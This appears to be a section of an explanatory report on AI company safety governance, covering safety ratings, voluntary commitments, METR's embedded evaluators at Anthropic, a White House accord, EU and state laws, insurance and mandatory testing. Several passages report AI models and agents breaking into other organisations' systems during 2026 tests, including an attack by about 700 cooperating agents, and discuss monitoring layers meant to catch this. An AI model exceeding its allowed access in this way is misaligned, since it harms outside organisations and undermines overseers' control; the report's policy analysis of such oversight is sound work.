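On risk governance, the scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. G42, an Emirati company, came second with 38%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%.

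Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The companies did much worse at setting up ways to challenge that decision. Eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven on having internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

A company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 75% on governance and 54% overall. This is encouraging because at least one company has already made each of those commitments. But it also means that a company could reach three times the median score by rewriting its framework, without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded companies' written commitments rather than their actions. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework promised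 to share evaluation results. Anthropic's scores also predate its February 2026 decision to weaken its promise to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what AI companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators, including bug bounties, whistleblowing rules and scores on standard safety tests. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

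Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | SaferAI overall | SaferAI governance | Safety Index overall | Safety Index governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The two overall rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the index's six areas, safety frameworks, uses the same four headings as SaferAI.

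Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share that concern. This may explain some of the harsh grades, especially for "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+. A strict panel can still rank companies correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. But Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers choose the safeguards.

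The institute's survey is another possible source of bias. Five companies answered it, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give the panel more to reward. The grades don't show which explanation is right.

Ratings can only change a company's behaviour if someone it cares about reads them. Job candidates may be the most important readers. Amodei writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This account favours his own company, but it is plausible because the industry is so short of experienced researchers.

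### Do better grades mean fewer incidents?

In the public record, companies with better grades in the index appear more likely to have had a model break into another organisation's systems. The four with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the four whose models did so during tests in 2026. If the other five companies had no such break-ins, four companies chosen at random from the nine would match the top four with a probability of one in 126.

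It would be silly to conclude that good safety practices cause break-ins. These companies have some of the most capable models, and they test them on difficult hacking tasks. They also publish more. The index rewards companies for reporting incidents, so the same disclosure can improve a company's grade and add to its known failures. Suppose one company has six incidents and discloses three, while another has 12 and discloses one. The second company looks three times safer, though it had twice as many incidents. (These numbers are invented.)

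The severity of incidents is also inconclusive. Anthropic had a better grade than OpenAI, and its three break-ins look less alarming than an attack by about 700 cooperating agents, but this is one comparison between two companies whose models faced very different obstacles.

Even with full disclosure, nine companies would be too few to test whether grades correlate with incidents. The correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The correlation between a work group's safety climate and its injuries is only about 0.39 in size. Researchers would need around 50 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and there are fewer than 50 frontier AI companies.

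Following each company over time, with the same search for incidents every quarter, would be more useful. The index only covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, before the summer's disclosures, so its next edition could at least show whether the panel's opinions changed afterward.

### Keeping voluntary promises

It is easier to study whether companies keep their promises. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

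Those zeros mean that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept that promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so one that scored zero may still have protected its weights.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues counted six that had not done so, including Mistral, even though the promise was unusually easy to check.

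### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can check things that a company would never publish. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the non-profit that studied the Hugging Face break-in, had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

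The right to publish is as important as access. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms come close to the promise that no company in SaferAI's study had made. They apparently took some bargaining, since Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

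Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. It is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One narrow question | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The consulting company Accenture is also an evaluator through its AI business, Faculty, whose work is to include model evaluations and adversarial testing.

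Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, which appears to confuse each company's planned investment with a fee to Accenture.

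A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess an AI company while doing other significant business with it. The history of financial auditing supports their argument. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. A harsh audit would have put both sums at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Accenture also has trouble meeting Anthropic's own standard. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it.

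METR doesn't accept payment for assessing risks, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. In an earlier assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Critics also object to personal connections. The American Conservative notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder that Holden Karnofsky co-founded before joining Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic, its investors and their associates directly control the institutions that would conduct the audits.

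In May 2026, METR publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, it objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. An organisation under Anthropic's control would probably not have published that review. Still, one critical review can't prove that METR will always be independent, and people from the same small community may share blind spots even when they are honest.

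A more practical worry is that there are only six evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that keeping up with its internal documents will take most of their time. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 per evaluator, and in August it had about 5,000 working AI agents per evaluator. Six people can't be expected to notice everything, but they could still investigate one incident thoroughly or check whether a particular monitor is running.

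More evaluators would create more security risks, since each needs access that a thief could exploit. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can tell Anthropic's leaders and the public that a model is dangerous, but neither METR nor the public can stop it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the evaluators can inform overseers better but give no one new formal authority.

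Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews with staff. That request became more important after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company cited the way he had communicated with METR.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers more of the industry than Anthropic's agreement with METR, but in much less detail. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

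The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Engineers monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

This structure might have helped OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The internal team would have been responsible for finding out that nobody was monitoring the evaluations, and the board committee would have had a source of information besides the managers. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a testing method. The accord also doesn't give the outside auditor a right to publish. A company could therefore comply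 by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow task and keeping the report private.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, although the signatories say its measures could later become law. Its best feature is probably that xAI, which failed the Safety Index, signed it. xAI has now publicly agreed to an outside audit, and journalists can ask who is doing the audit.

### What the laws reach

The European Union's rules cover a company's internal resources most extensively. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

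The code's chapter on safety and security requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking these risks at every level of the organisation. Management must ensure that the people responsible have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The code also calls for a healthy risk culture. The signs it suggests include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, pay that doesn't encourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns.

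Much of this matches the evidence from other industries. The code is also the only one of these rules under which giving too little compute to the people managing risk could be a breach. But "appropriate" is vague and the code sets no minimum, so a company that gives safety 2% or 6% of its research compute can't easily tell whether it complies.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports with their directors at least once a quarter. This last rule may be more powerful than it sounds, because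 it gives the board information that managers haven't selected.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic has supported both state laws and a third measure, SB 315 in Illinois, according to The Decoder.

| | In force | Internal resources and authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Responsibilities, staff, money, compute, risk culture | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
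| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Company describes its own governance; directors see staff reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Company describes its own safety practices | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A European fine could be much larger, since three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

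SB 53 also allows fines against a company that breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

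Fining companies for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to halt development at a specified threshold. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would reduce this problem, as would having outsiders judge whether the framework is good enough.

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The federal government has intervened more forcefully using other powers. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security under export-control rules. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies at the government's request.

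Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former member of Trump's White House staff, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory approval process with no known requirements, and that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it. If that is right, the government had taken the launch decision away from the companies but given them little reason to improve any particular safeguard, because they couldn't tell which improvement would get a model approved.

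### Insurance

Insurers could also set requirements for AI companies and enforce them with higher premiums instead of fines. The difficulty is *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, examines when an insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

In an invented example, a $30 million safeguard lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But a company that is fully insured at a fixed premium saves nothing by installing it. If the insurer inspects the safeguard and cuts the premium by $50 million, the company comes out $20 million ahead. The insurer can also refuse to cover a company without the safeguard, or make the company pay part of every claim.

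Trout's article finds that insurance has the most potential where the market does little to discipline companies, as with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. AI break-ins fit this description well. The article also lists ways insurers have failed elsewhere, such as charging too little in order to win business and encouraging clients to meet requirements only formally or hide information.

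Trout therefore wants a narrow legal requirement that AI companies insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. They could not use an insurer owned by a single company. Under joint ownership, each company would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it would help pay for their accidents.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The proposal's main weakness is that insurers set premiums from past losses, and few large AI accidents have happened. An insurer would also need almost as much access to the AI company as an embedded evaluator has, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

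### Mandatory testing and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. According to Hot Air's summary, the tests would cover biology, cyber attacks, loss of control and other risks to national security. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would also have to assess risks before internal training and use. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused.

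That last provision matters because a company protected from lawsuits by following the rules would have little reason to do more than the rules required.

The American Conservative argues that such rules would create a cartel because only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that Anthropic would therefore be asking the government to suppress its competition. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $50 million a year (an invented figure) would take 5% of a $1 billion budget but only 0.2% of a $25 billion one.

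How far this applies depends on which companies the rules cover. Anthropic's June proposal covers only companies that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a well-funded newcomer could be covered because it can spend over $1 billion on research before it sells anything. This is the kind of company most likely to challenge Anthropic.

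Some of Amodei's proposals would restrict the leaders most. For example, he wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, which would give rivals time to catch up. That wait could also protect the leading companies as a group, because a newcomer with a better method would have to wait too. On balance, the cartel charge is a good reason to examine the thresholds, but not to reject testing.

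The supply of testers may be a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo annual audits of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their frameworks are adequate, which would address the incentive to write vague ones.

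amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a pseudonymous commentary, accepts that the bill spares small companies, but fears that too few organisations will qualify as assessors. A nine-month queue would be a nuisance for a company with $132 billion in the bank, and could bankrupt one with a year's worth of cash. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen this danger, since they would have government auditors examine the market for assessors every year.

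If many assessors do qualify, companies could look for the most lenient one. Suppose each of five assessors independently has a 70% chance of spotting that a model is dangerous. An assessor picked at random would miss the danger 30% of the time. A company that could consult all five privately and publish the most favourable report would get a clean one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). Anthropic's June framework would counter this with a system for rating assessors and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder. This would also address much of the worry about Anthropic's friends, since the company would no longer choose its own assessor.

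Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar says the country must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Regulators would still need most of the same tests, evaluators and access under a ban, because they would have to decide which models are too powerful to control, preferably before anyone finishes training one. They would not have to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough for such a model.
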